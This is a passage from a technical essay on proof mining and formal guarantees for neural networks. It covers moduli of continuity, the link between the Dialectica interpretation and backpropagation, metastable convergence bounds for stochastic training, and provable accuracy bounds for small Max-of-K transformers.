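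Weak König's lemma, which mathematicians use in many compactness arguments, works the same way. If a collection of finite sequences of 0s and 1s contains every initial segment of its members and has arbitrarily long members, then by the lemma there is an infinite sequence whose initial segments all belong to the collection. No general method computes this infinite sequence, but its entries are 0 or 1, so the function that is 1 everywhere majorizes it. The minimum principle for continuous functions also works this way, because one can encode the minimum point by a function with a known majorant.

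In general, using a principle in a proof does not make a bound harder to extract if the principle has the form "for every w there exists an x no larger than r(w) such that for all y, B(x, y, w)", where r is known and one can check B. This is because the bound on x is already part of the statement. Ferreira adds that the proof that the extracted bound is correct may need a stronger version of the principle, in which a single function provides the x for every w. The stronger version is true whenever the original is, so the bound is still correct.

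### How moduli compose

A modulus for a function F is a function ω that gives a δ for each ε in the definition of continuity. If two inputs differ by less than ω(ε), their outputs differ by less than ε.

Apart from some details about how to represent real numbers, a modulus is the backward half of the implication "if x = x′, then F(x) = F(x′)", which is true of every function F. Two numbers are equal if they differ by less than every positive tolerance, so a challenge to the conclusion is a tolerance ε for the outputs. The functional interpretation turns ε into a tolerance ω(ε) for the inputs, where ω is the modulus.

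To combine "if A then B" with "if B then C", one has to combine their functions. Call them F₁ and G₁ for the first implication and F₂ and G₂ for the second. The combined witness is F₂(F₁(x)). If someone challenges it with w, G₂ turns w into a challenge to F₁(x), and G₁ turns that into a challenge to x. The combined backward function is therefore

G₁(x, G₂(F₁(x), w)).

Barbarossa and Powell call this rule fundamental to the interpretation. For two lemmas with moduli ω₁ and ω₂, it gives the modulus ω₁(ω₂(ε)), which applies the second lemma's modulus to the tolerance ε first.

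For example, take a number between 0 and 10, square it, and then take the square root.

1. The squares of x and x′ differ by (x + x′) times the difference between x and x′. This is at most 20 times the difference, so ω₁(ε) = ε/20.
2. The square roots of two numbers differ by at most the square root of their difference, so ω₂(ε) = ε².
3. For a final tolerance of 0.1, the squares must differ by less than 0.01, and the inputs therefore by less than 0.0005.

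The two steps together return x, so an input tolerance of 0.1 would have been enough. The combined modulus is 200 times stricter than necessary, although neither ω₁ nor ω₂ is too strict by itself. Squaring magnifies errors most near 10, and the square root magnifies them most near 0. Each modulus has to cover the worst case for its own step, but no single input produces both worst cases.

The full rule can avoid most of this loss because G₂ receives F₁(x) as well as the challenge. If x is 5, the square is 25. Any number within 0.99 of 25 has a square root within 0.1 of 5, and any number within 0.098 of 5 has a square within 0.99 of 25. So the input tolerance at x = 5 is 0.098, which is almost the best possible. Getting this figure requires computing the intermediate value, 25, before passing the tolerance back. But the figure holds only at x = 5, whereas 0.0005 is valid for every input from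 0 to 10.

### The link with backpropagation

To train a network, the algorithm has to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Backpropagation does this with reverse-mode differentiation. The computer runs the network forward and stores the activations of every layer, then works back from the output, using the derivative of each layer at the stored activations.

Reverse derivatives combine by the chain rule in the same way that G₁ and G₂ do. In the example, squaring has derivative 10 at 5, and the square root has derivative 1/10 at 25. Backpropagation starts with 1 at the output, multiplies it by 1/10 and then by 10, and gets 1, which is the correct derivative.

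Kerjean and Pédrot (2022), in *∂ is for Dialectica*, go beyond this resemblance and claim that the Dialectica translation is a reverse differentiation algorithm in which some properties of differentiation "have been forgotten". One of these is linearity. In differentiation, doubling the number that comes back from the output doubles the result, but G need not behave this way.

Their theorem concerns a version of Gödel's translation that Pédrot developed in 2014 for programs in the simply typed lambda-calculus, not Gödel's original translation of arithmetic. In this minimal programming language, one can only define and apply functions, and every function has fixed input and output types. Barbarossa presents the result for this language with pairs added, in mathematical models where programs have derivatives.

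The differential lambda-calculus of Ehrhard and Regnier defines the derivative of such a program by replacing one use of a variable at a time and adding up the results. Kerjean (2023), in conference slides with the same title, gives the example of a program that computes f(x, x). Its derivative includes the terms f(v, x) and f(x, v), where v is the change in x. According to the theorem, the backward part of Pédrot's translation equals this derivative run in reverse.

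Kerjean warns that something can obey the chain rule without being differentiation. One difference appears when a program uses a value twice, so that two results come back to the same place. Backpropagation adds them, which happens constantly in a transformer because many attention heads read the same vector. Pédrot's translation keeps both in a collection, which can play the role of a sum. Gödel's original chooses one of them, and Kohlenbach's version takes the larger bound. The versions that analysts use for proof mining therefore have the same forward and backward passes as backpropagation, but combine the returned results differently.

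Barbarossa and Powell work with Gödel's version and prove a different result. They define a small language, LOOP_D, whose primitive commands each have a forward part and a backward part. Programs can run commands in sequence, choose between them with "if", and repeat them with "while" if the loop provably ends. During the forward run, the machine stores each intermediate state and the matching backward part on stacks. During the backward run, it removes them in reverse order and applies the backward parts. They prove that the two runs compute exactly the forward and backward functions that the functional interpretation assigns to the program. The theorem covers only this language, but they conjecture that it extends to the other programs that can be extracted from proofs.

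If the backward parts are reverse derivatives and the program only executes commands in sequence, the backward run is ordinary backpropagation. But in the logic, a backward part is supposed to justify an implication from a statement about the state before the command to one about the state after it. Barbarossa and Powell write that it is "currently unclear" to them for which statements derivatives do this. The procedure runs with derivatives, but nobody has identified a natural class of statements that it would prove.

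A derivative also can't replace a modulus in a guarantee, because it describes only what happens immediately around one input. Suppose a network replaces negative numbers with zero and then multiplies the result by a weight of 1,000. At the input −0.01, the output and the derivative are both 0, so backpropagation gives a sensitivity of zero. But if the input moves by 0.02, to 0.01, the output rises to 10. The combined modulus of the two steps, ε/1,000, is valid at every input.

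Kerjean asks whether proof mining is itself reverse differentiation applied to proofs, and whether it differentiates the function that takes ε to a modulus. Her slides leave this open. The answer probably can't be as simple as "moduli are derivatives", because the square root has the modulus ε² on the non-negative numbers but no finite derivative at 0.

One could still use the shared structure with moduli instead of derivatives, though this is an inference, and neither pair of researchers does it for a trained network. Each layer would be a primitive command, with the layer's computation as its forward part and a modulus as its backward part. The state would contain the activations for both the original and the altered input. The composition rule would then give a proved input tolerance for the whole network, provided someone had first proved that each layer's modulus is correct, since LOOP_D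 takes such facts as axioms. An engineer who combined the same moduli by hand would get the same tolerance, and losses like the factor of 200 can multiply over many layers.

Such a tolerance would guarantee that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, but not that the output is correct. The calculation also wouldn't use a mechanistic explanation, because every layer has a modulus whether or not anyone understands what the layer does.

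## Constructive and classical reasoning about networks

An analyst needs the negative translation only where classical and constructive logic disagree, and whether they disagree about networks depends on the claim. The analyst therefore needs to check, for each kind of claim, the first premise, that its logical form allows bounds to be extracted.

### One network and finitely many inputs

Running a fixed network on a finite list of inputs and counting its correct answers would settle any claim about its accuracy on that list. For example, it would settle whether a language model answers correctly on at least 90% of all ten-token passages, given some rule for what counts as correct. Constructive logic therefore accepts "the claim is true or it is false" for such claims.

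The same is true of more complicated claims. "There is a token that makes the model fail when placed in front of any passage" has a "for all" after the "there exists", like the statement about programs that never stop, but here both range over finite lists, so a program can try every token with every passage. If someone proves by contradiction that such a token exists, the program will find it. And if a theorem of this kind leaves a number unspecified, the largest number on the list is a trivial majorant, which anyone can write down without reading the proof.

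Premise 1 therefore holds for these claims, but for a reason that makes proof mining unnecessary. The obstacle is the time enumeration takes. At a billion passages per second, checking all of the roughly 10^47 ten-token passages would take about 3 × 10^30 years. There are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. A proof can help here only if it is much shorter than the enumeration.

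The argument also needs a fixed limit on input length. A program that repeatedly calls a model and keeps notes in unlimited memory may run forever, so the halting problem can apply to such programs.

Finally, "the network" has to mean a specific program. Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of the operations matters. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. A computer that uses standard double precision and rounds down gets 0 if it works from left to right, because it can't store 2^53 + 1 exactly. It gets 1 if it subtracts 2^53 before adding the 1.

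According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), such differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verification programs produce, because those proofs concern an idealised network with exact arithmetic. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail to determine which calculation the computer will perform. Enumeration avoids the problem if one runs the deployed program itself. If parallel hardware adds numbers in an order that varies between runs, the claim has to cover every possible order, but there are only finitely many.

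### Exact real numbers

Most mathematical work on networks ignores rounding and treats the activations as real numbers. No finite calculation can confirm that two real numbers are equal, because it would have to check every tolerance. If two scores differ, computing them to more and more digits will eventually show which is larger, but if they are equal, the computation may never show that. Constructive logic therefore doesn't accept "the first score is larger, or it is not" for arbitrary real numbers. This affects transformers even on a finite list of passages, since softmax uses the exponential function, whose values usually have infinitely many digits.

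A small tolerance removes the difficulty. A program that computes both scores to enough digits can always establish either that the first is larger than the second or that the first is less than the second plus 0.001. To prove a lower bound on accuracy, the program can count only the passages on which it has confirmed that the correct answer has the higher score. Given enough time, it will miss only exact ties.

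When there are infinitely many inputs, a theorem about real numbers can also hide a number. Kohlenbach and Oliva call a theorem "incomplete" if it leaves out numerical information, and one of their examples is the statement that f(x) is greater than 0, which doesn't indicate how much greater. Suppose someone proves that a continuous network gives the correct label the highest score on every image in a compact region. Then the correct label's score exceeds the others by at least some margin m > 0 throughout the region. If the proof uses only the principles that their metatheorem covers, one can extract a positive lower bound for m from it. This is an inference from the metatheorem, and it may have little practical value, because a proof about a particular network usually consists of numerical estimates that already include a margin.

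Whether a program can decide every claim about a region of real inputs is a separate question. If a network's only nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each use of ReLU has two cases, and the network is linear within each combination of cases. When linear inequalities describe the region and the property, a program can decide such a claim by checking every combination, though this can take exponentially long.

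Other networks use the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or the related function tanh. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that a general method for verifying networks with these functions exists if and only if there is a general method for deciding whether statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function are true. Alfred Tarski asked whether the second method exists, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still listed the question as open in April 2026.

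*Verisig* (2018) reports that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, and proves it without the conjecture for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions. It also describes how to avoid the question by requiring only "δ-decidability", which lets the program answer "possibly unsafe" whenever a change of size δ to the problem would make the network unsafe. As with the scores, the difficulty is in cases exactly on the boundary, which a user can avoid by accepting a tolerance.

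### Networks that exist, but of what size?

Classical and constructive proofs differ much more when the claim covers infinitely many networks. The best-known example is the universal approximation theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989 for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Each unit applies the sigmoid to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For every continuous function f on a cube and every ε > 0, some such network stays within ε of f on the whole cube.

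Cybenko argued by contradiction. Suppose networks of this kind, whatever their size, can't come arbitrarily close to some continuous function. The Hahn-Banach and Riesz representation theorems then let us assign positive and negative weights to the parts of the cube, not all zero, so that the weighted total of every network's output is zero. A very steep sigmoid is almost a step, so the weights on one side of any flat cut through the cube must also add up to zero. This is possible only if all the weights are zero, which is a contradiction.

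The proof gives no number of units, because the assumption it refutes is about networks of all sizes at once. To get a number, one would have to work with networks up to a given size, much as Arikök and colleagues worked with pieces up to a given length. One would also need information about f, most naturally a modulus of continuity, because no single size is enough for all continuous functions. For a function of one variable whose slope is at most 1, one can construct a network directly by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into ten pieces and using one steep sigmoid for each jump from one piece's value to the next. This comes within about 0.1 of f with about ten units. But in ten dimensions, a grid with ten cells per side has 10^10 cells.

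Andrew Barron proved a theorem in 1993 that does give a size. It requires a number C that measures how strongly f oscillates, calculated from f's decomposition into waves. For every n, there is a network with n sigmoid units whose mean squared error on a ball of radius r is at most

(2rC)²/n.

If 2rC is 1, then 100 units are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, whatever the number of inputs. (C itself can grow quickly with the number of inputs, so the theorem doesn't make every high-dimensional problem easy.)

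Apart from a constant, such an f is an average of infinitely many suitably scaled units. If n of them are drawn at random and averaged, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected one. This is still an existence proof, since it doesn't identify that draw, but it does show how many units are enough for a given error.

Barron's theorem gives a number that Cybenko's doesn't, but it also assumes more about f. It bounds the average error, which allows large errors on rare inputs, while Cybenko's theorem covers every input. As with the proofs about primes, the number depends on the argument and the information that goes into it. Neither theorem describes a trained network, because training may not find the network that the theorem provides.

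### Convergence without a rate

Statements about training often have the form in which extraction fails. For example, the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) converges if for every ε > 0 there exists a step n such that for all later steps i and j, the losses at i and j differ by less than ε. A rate of convergence is a function that gives such an n for each ε.

A loss that never increases and stays between 0 and 1 must converge, but Ernst Specker showed in 1949 that such sequences can lack a computable rate of convergence. One version of his sequence uses a numbered list of all computer programs. The loss starts at 1, and at step n it equals 1 minus the sum of 2^(−(p+1)) over all programs p up to number n that stop within n steps. This is easy to compute for any n.

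With a computable rate, we could solve the halting problem. To find out whether program p ever stops, we could use the rate to find a step N, at least as large as p, after which the loss changes by less than 2^(−(p+1)), and then run p for N steps. If p hasn't stopped by then, it never will, because stopping later would lower the loss by at least 2^(−(p+1)).

No ordinary training run looks like this. But the example shows that knowing only that a sequence never increases and stays between 0 and 1 is not enough to give a convergence rate, so no analysis of the convergence proof can extract one.

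Proof mining then aims for metastability, a finite version of convergence. For every ε and every function g, there is an n such that the sequence changes by less than ε between step n and step n + g(n). Here g sets the length of the window, which may depend on where the window starts. Metastability is equivalent to convergence, but only in classical logic. If a sequence doesn't converge, then for some ε there is a change of at least ε after every n, and one can choose g so that the window always includes that change. In the functional interpretation, g is the challenge, like the function c in the example about least values.

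Neri, Pischke and Powell (2026), in *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness*, trace explicit uses of metastability to Kohlenbach and credit Terence Tao with rediscovering and popularising it. For a monotone sequence between 0 and K, let g̃(n) = n + g(n) be the step at which a window starting at n ends. A suitable window starts no later than the step reached by applying g̃ repeatedly, starting from 0, K/ε times (rounded up).

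For example, if the loss never increases and stays between 0 and 1, the windows are 1,000 steps long, and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. So the loss changes by at most 0.01 in some 1,000-step window that starts by step 100,000. Otherwise, it would fall by more than 0.01 in each of the first 100 windows, and so by more than 1 in total, which is impossible for a loss between 0 and 1.

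The bound becomes much larger if the window has to grow. Suppose the quiet period must be one step longer than the whole run before it, so that g(n) = n + 1. The windows then end at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and after 100 windows the bound is 2^100 − 1, or about 10^30 steps.

Even a long quiet window doesn't show that training has finished, because the loss may fall sharply right after it. A fluctuation bound limits how many separate changes of at least ε can occur. In the example there can be at most 100, but they can come at any time. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, point out that a rate yields a fluctuation bound, which in turn yields a metastable bound, but that neither step can be reversed in general. They describe the search for a quiet window as learning. One guesses that the window starts at 0, moves the guess to the end of the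 window each time it fails, and knows in advance the maximum number of times the guess may have to change.

### Training with random samples

In practice, each training step uses a random sample of the data, so the loss goes up as well as down. Until a few years ago, proof mining had been applied to probability theory only in isolated case studies. Since then, Morenikeji Neri, Nicholas Pischke, Paulo Oliva and Thomas Powell have written a series of papers on this application, many of them in 2025 and 2026.

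Neri and Pischke first proved a general metatheorem for probability theory, and Neri and Powell then studied martingales. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the current one. Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale that is never negative converges with probability one. A sequence without randomness can be a supermartingale, so Specker's example rules out a general computable rate of convergence here too.

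Neri and Powell proved a metastable version. Let K be greater than 1 and above the expected starting value. In the form that *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* gives, one of the first 200 × (K/(λε))² or so windows is quiet with probability greater than 1 − λ, meaning that the sequence changes by less than ε within it. The proof runs as follows:

1. The probability that the sequence ever reaches 2K/λ is less than λ/2, so one can concentrate on the range below that value.
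2. Cut the range into bands of width at most ε/4. A change of ε within a window then crosses at least one whole band.
3. Imagine a gambler who starts betting on the sequence whenever it is above a band and stops when it has fallen below it. Each such fall costs the gambler at least the width of the band. Since the sequence can't go below zero, the expected number of falls through a band is at most K divided by its width.
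4. Adding up the crossings over all bands limits how many windows can contain a change of ε with probability λ or more.

With K close to 1, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the bound is about 200 million windows, compared with 100 for the never-increasing loss. If each window has 1,000 steps, this is 200 billion steps. But the bound requires almost no information, and it is the same for all probability distributions with the same K.

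Because training is random, we must also distinguish a window that is quiet in one run from a window that is quiet in most runs. Suppose many training runs differ only in their random samples, and each has a never-increasing loss between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.01, every run has a quiet window among its first 100, but 100 windows may not be enough to find one that is quiet in more than 90% of the runs. Neri and Powell construct an example that, in these terms, divides the runs into ten equal groups that take turns, so that in every window one group's loss changes by 0.01. Each group can do this 100 times, so it can take about 1,000 windows to reach one that is quiet in more than 90% of the runs.

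*A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (Neri, Oliva and Pischke, April 2026) gives metatheorems for statements that hold with probability one. These guarantee computable bounds that don't depend on the underlying probability space. The extracted bounds are correct even if the proof they come from uses a principle of "uniform boundedness" that is false in ordinary set theory.

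The same paper explains why researchers often find fluctuation bounds in this area, although no general metatheorem guarantees them. In the known cases, the part of the proof that limits the number of fluctuations is close to constructive, so the analyst can extract a bound from it. The next step of the same proof, from "finitely many fluctuations" to "the sequence converges", is nonconstructive.

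### What this gives for stochastic gradient methods

Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, estimates from a random sample how the loss changes with each weight and then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Many proofs that such methods converge rely on a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. It concerns nonnegative random quantities with

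expected X_(n+1), given the past ≤ (1 + A_n) X_n − B_n + C_n.

Here X_n measures how far the method is from its goal, B_n is the progress made in step n, and A_n and C_n are disturbances. If the disturbances have finite sums, then with probability one X_n converges and the total progress is finite.

Neri and Powell's quantitative version requires bounds on the disturbances and on the expected starting value. It gives a metastable bound for X_n and an explicit bound on the total progress, which is often easier to use. For a loss without sharp corners, one can usually take X_n to be the loss and B_n to be roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Since the total progress is bounded, the gradient can't stay large forever.

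Suppose that the loss starts at about 1, that A_n is always 0, and that the noise terms C_n add up to less than 1. Then, with probability above 90%, the squared length of the gradient falls below 0.01 at least once before the step sizes add up to about 20,000. At a constant step size of 0.1, they reach that total after about 200,000 steps. But with constant steps, the noise terms have a finite sum only if the noise fades. The usual remedy is to shrink the steps, which can enormously increase the number of steps needed. Also, a small gradient only means that the loss is nearly flat around the current weights, and the loss may still be high.

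A full rate needs more information. In *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes*, Neri, Pischke and Powell use a modulus that translates "progress has become slow" into "the solution is near". How much the modulus helps depends on its form. In one example, X_n is the squared distance to the best weights and starts at 1, A_n is 0, the step sizes are 2/(n + 2), and the noise terms are 1/(n + 2)². The expected progress per unit of step size is at least the expected X_n. Their general theorem guarantees that the expected X_n stays below 0.01 only after more than 10^73 steps. Their theorem for the case where progress is proportional to the remaining distance guarantees this after 199 steps. The general theorem uses little more than the sums of the step sizes and the noise terms, while the special one uses each individual step size and noise term.

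This work assumes that there is only one solution, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, so a solution usually comes with many others. *Convergence guarantees for stochastic algorithms solving non-unique problems in metric spaces* (Pischke and Powell, 2026) allows many solutions. It replaces the uniqueness assumption with a modulus of regularity τ. If the expected error of an approximate solution is below τ(ε), then its expected distance from the nearest true solution is below ε. From this modulus, the paper constructs full rates of convergence, which are computable whenever the modulus and a few other inputs are.

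Without regularity, Neri, Pischke and Powell still obtain a metastable bound if bounded regions of the space are compact. To do this, they had to rebuild much of martingale theory using "finitary" martingales, which satisfy the defining condition only approximately and for finitely many steps.

Both results assume that each step, on average and apart from small errors, takes the method no further from any solution. Methods for convex problems often satisfy this condition because the solutions form a single region without gaps. But suppose a single weight has two solutions, at −1 and 1. Any step from 0.5 towards 1 moves away from −1. Swapping hidden units creates the same situation in a network, so these theorems don't cover ordinary training as a whole, though they might apply near one group of solutions.

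All these bounds concern training procedures, not a particular trained network. They hold for every process that satisfies the assumptions, though most allow some probability of failure. Once training has stopped, we can test the network directly, and we cannot learn from a bound on the number of steps what any attention head computes. The bounds could still help people who design training methods. Neri, Pischke and Powell conjecture that if their theorems were built into a proof assistant, a computer could automatically generate rates from formalised convergence proofs.

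### Explanations that exist but that nobody can find

Existence claims can also be about explanations. For example, someone might prove that every network of a certain kind has an explanation of at most 1,000 characters from which a computer can verify that the network's accuracy is at least 90%. Under ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture about estimates, a suitable explanation likewise exists for each network, but the principle doesn't provide a way to find it.

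This is not a problem for the functional interpretation, which requires a computable function that takes each network to its explanation. One such function lists all texts of up to 1,000 characters and returns the first one that passes the check. But with 100 possible characters, there are about 10^2000 such texts. Proof mining can extract bounds like this length limit from existence proofs, but here the bound only makes the search finite, not feasible. Interpretability researchers therefore need a stronger requirement than computability.

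The situation is worse if no finite check can confirm an explanation. Moduli of regularity are the closest example in the proof-mining literature, though they are not explanations of networks. Kohlenbach (2026) notes in *On the Computational Content of Moduli of Regularity and their Logical Strength* that every continuous function on a compact space that is zero somewhere has such a modulus, but that in general one can't hope to compute it. This is true even for functions on [0, 1] with bounded slope.

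A small example shows why. Let v be 2^(−t) if a given computer program stops at step t, and 0 if it never stops. We can compute v to any precision by running the program for long enough. For a weight x from 0 to 1, let the loss F(x) be the smaller of x and 1 − x + v. There is always a perfect solution at x = 0. There is a second one at x = 1 if the program never stops; otherwise the loss there is v, which is positive.

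A modulus of regularity must give a number k such that every weight with a loss below 2^(−k) is within 1/2 of a perfect solution. Given k, we can run the program for k steps. If it stopped at a later step t, the loss at 1 would be 2^(−t), which is below 2^(−k). But the only perfect solution would be at 0, a distance of 1 away, which contradicts the choice of k. So a program that hasn't stopped after k steps never will, and a method that computed k for every program would solve the halting problem.

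By contrast, proof mining can often extract a computable modulus when the solution is unique, as in Chebyshev approximation. If the example always had only one perfect solution, nobody would need to determine whether a nearly perfect solution is a second perfect one.

Kohlenbach also proves that a fixed procedure can use a modulus of regularity to compute a point where a function is zero, provided such a point exists and the function is continuous on a compact space and given in the usual computable form. The procedure searches a fine grid for a point where the function is nearly zero. The modulus guarantees that a true zero is close by, so the next search can use a finer grid around that point. Without the modulus, the procedure might keep searching around a point with no true zero nearby, and this would become clear only much later.

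## What an explanation needs before it counts as a proof

Suppose researchers have a good explanation of a network and want a guarantee from it. Premise 2 is that they can restate the explanation's steps as inequalities with error terms. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied are a good test of this premise because the explanation of how they work fits into one sentence and the relevant numbers are easy to measure.

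### A transformer that picks the largest number

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, the input is four tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each model's only layer is an attention layer with one head. At the last position, the model scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences. On average, the models answer correctly on 99.92% of all inputs.

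Apart from the effects of token order, three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns determine everything such a model does:

- The attention table contains the attention score for each pair of a last token and a token it might attend to.
- The copying table contains the amount that attending to a given token adds to the score of each answer.
- The direct table contains the amount that the last token adds to each answer's score along a path that bypasses the attention head.

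Singular value decomposition splits the attention table into a sum of simple patterns and gives the size of each. The first pattern has a size of about 7,800 and the second only about 13. In the first pattern, the score hardly depends on the last token but rises steadily with the size of the token the head might attend to. In the copying table, the large entries are those where the token and the answer are the same number. The entries in the direct table are small. The explanation is therefore that the head attends more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to.

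### From the sentence to an inequality

If we ignore token order, the score of an answer w is exactly

the sum over the four tokens t of (attention share of t) × copy(t, w), plus direct(last token, w).

Gross and colleagues report average sizes for each part across their models. Increasing a token by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236. Because softmax uses the exponential function, this multiplies the token's attention relative to the others by e^1.236, or about 3.442. Attending to a token raises that token's score above another answer's by 21.68 on average. The entries in the direct table have a size of about 2.54, so the direct path could add about 5.1 more to a wrong answer's score than to the right one's.

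On the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the share of attention on 40 is 3.442/(3.442 + 3), or 53.4%, and the three 39s share the other 46.6%. Copying therefore puts 40 ahead of 39 by 21.68 × (0.534 − 0.466), or about 1.5. Since the direct path might subtract 5.1, this calculation doesn't prove that the model answers 40. With 38s instead of 39s, the ratio is 3.442², or about 11.8, and the share on 40 rises to 79.8%. The lead is then about 12.9, which is enough to prove that the model answers 40. Someone who knew only the one-sentence explanation would expect the right answer in both cases.

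These are averages, which don't prove anything about a particular input, so a proof has to use the worst entries in each table. Gross and colleagues give figures nearer to the worst case for one model they examined closely. When this model attends to the largest token, copying puts the right answer ahead of every other answer by at least 7 in about 96% of cases. But attending to a smaller token can typically favour some wrong answer over the right one by about 43. The table compares the two sets of figures for one maximum and three copies of a smaller number, using the average attention ratio for both.

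| Gap between the maximum and the other three | Attention share of the maximum | Lead with the average figures | Lead with the near-worst figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4% | 1.5 | −16.3 |
| 2 | 79.8% | 12.9 | −3.1 |
| 3 | 93.1% | 18.7 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 97.9% | 20.8 | 6.0 |

The lead has to exceed 5.1. With the average figures, a gap of 2 between the maximum and any smaller token is enough, but with the near-worst figures the gap has to be 4. In about 83% of all sequences, every token either equals the maximum or is at least 4 below it. So even if the near-worst figures held for every token, an argument based on this rule alone would guarantee an accuracy of only about 83%, although the models are right 99.92% of the time.

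### What the sentence leaves out

The calculation becomes a proof once we replace the averages with five constants:

- a is the smallest amount by which the attention score rises per unit of token size.
- b is the largest advantage in attention score that one position can have over another.
- D is the smallest lead that copying gives the right answer when the head attends to the maximum.
- W is the largest lead that a smaller token can give a wrong answer.
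- E is the most that everything else can favour a wrong answer.

If every smaller token is at least g below the maximum, the maximum's share of attention p is at least 1/(1 + 3e^(b − ag)). The model is then certain to answer correctly if

pD − (1 − p)W − E > 0.

Each constant involves a "for all" that the original sentence doesn't contain. "Attends more to larger tokens" has to become a claim about all pairs of tokens and every possible last token. "Copies what it attends to" has to hold for every token, and in this form it is false. For tokens up to about 6, attending to the token often raises the score of some other answer more than the token's own. This hardly affects accuracy, because such a token is the right answer only if all four tokens are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. A proof has to account for those sequences, but it can do so by counting them as errors.

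The sentence also has no error terms. The head attends more to the maximum but never only to it, and W measures how much damage the remaining attention can do.

The claim that nothing else interferes is the easiest to overlook. Besides the direct path, token order also has a small effect, changing attention scores by about 0.31 on average, which Gross and colleagues call negligible. But if the position of the 40 in our example lowered its score by 0.31 relative to the 39s, the attention ratio would fall from 3.442 to about 2.5. The three 39s together would then receive more attention than the 40, and copying would favour the wrong answer.

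### Ordinary and pessimal ablation

Gross and colleagues tested the effect of position by ordinary ablation. When they set the position-dependent part of the attention score to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is good evidence that position rarely matters, but position could still decide the answer for some inputs.

Causal scrubbing is a more systematic form of ablation that Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues published in 2022. The researcher writes down which information each part of the network is supposed to use, then replaces each part's activations with those from other, randomly chosen inputs that agree on that information. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. For Max-of-K, if the hypothesis is that the direct path doesn't matter, we could take that path's contribution from the last token of any other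 sequence. Causal scrubbing tests many parts of an explanation together and, unlike setting activations to zero, keeps them realistic. But its result is an average over random replacements, and harmful combinations may be too rare to appear in the sample or to affect the average.

In pessimal ablation, Gross and colleagues replace the unexplained parts of the model with whatever values minimise its performance, and they count an input as correct only if the answer is still right. The final count is therefore a lower bound on the model's true accuracy.

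The three methods can give different results on the input 40, 39, 39, 39. With the average figures, setting the direct path to zero leaves 40 ahead by 1.5, so the input passes. Causal scrubbing would draw the direct path's contribution from other sequences, so the input might pass on some draws and fail on others. Pessimal ablation subtracts the full 5.1, so the input fails even if the real direct path increases 40's lead.

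The bound is useless unless the worst case is limited. If the attention shares could be anything, the worst case would give the maximum no attention, and Gross and colleagues note that the resulting accuracy bound is 0%. The first half of the explanation, that attention rises with token size, prevents this because small tokens can't take much attention away from a much larger one.

Finding the worst case takes care because the token that does most to raise a wrong answer may receive little attention. A token 4 below the maximum receives about 41 times less attention than a token 1 below it, so it must raise the wrong answer about 41 times as much per unit of attention to have the same effect. Gross and colleagues therefore had to prove which combinations of tokens are worst. They proved, for example, that if the last token and the positions of the maximum are fixed, filling the remaining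 positions with different smaller tokens is never worse than filling them all with whichever single smaller token is worst. This result, which lets a proof cover many sequences by checking a few, is also missing from the explanation.

### How this compares with proof mining

Gross and colleagues don't compare their work to proof mining, so the comparison here is an inference. The closest similarity is the need to choose a quantitative form for each statement. For Edelstein's theorem, measuring the shortening as a ratio instead of a difference gave a far better bound. For Max-of-K, the weakest reading of "attends more to larger tokens" is that the maximum gets more attention than any other single token. With four tokens, this guarantees it only a little over a quarter of the attention, which is not enough. The useful version is that the ratio of attention between two tokens grows by a fixed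 factor for each unit of difference in their size, and someone has to notice that this is both true and strong enough.

But a proof miner starts with a correct proof, and often with a metatheorem that guarantees a bound. Someone trying to prove an explanation of a neural network starts with a sentence that is true for most tokens and false for a few, and has no guarantee that the constants will be good enough. Their work is more like proving a theorem for the first time, with a good idea of why it is true.

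A proof miner can assume true "for all" statements without proving them, but for Max-of-K, proving them is most of the work. The relevant tables have only 4,096 entries each, so a computer can find the worst entries without running the model on 16.8 million sequences. The numbers in the bound therefore come from the weights, and the explanation only determines which numbers to compute.

Gross and colleagues' proofs make this division explicit. They first prove that, for any weights, their program never returns a number above the model's true accuracy. Then they run the program on a particular model's weights. The explanation guided them in writing the program, but it is not a premise of the proof. If the explanation is wrong for some model, the program will probably return a low number, but that number will still be a valid lower bound. In proof mining, by contrast, a false lemma can make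 the extracted bound false.

Premise 2 therefore holds for Max-of-K, but in a weaker form than one would expect from the original argument. One can turn the explanation into inequalities only after adding exceptions, constants and a claim about everything the explanation leaves out.

### Faithful explanations

Even a highly faithful explanation may not contain the missing material. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, depends on how closely the activations that an explanation predicts at each layer match the model's own over some distribution of inputs. The definition doesn't specify how close the match has to be, or whether it has to be close on every input or only on average.

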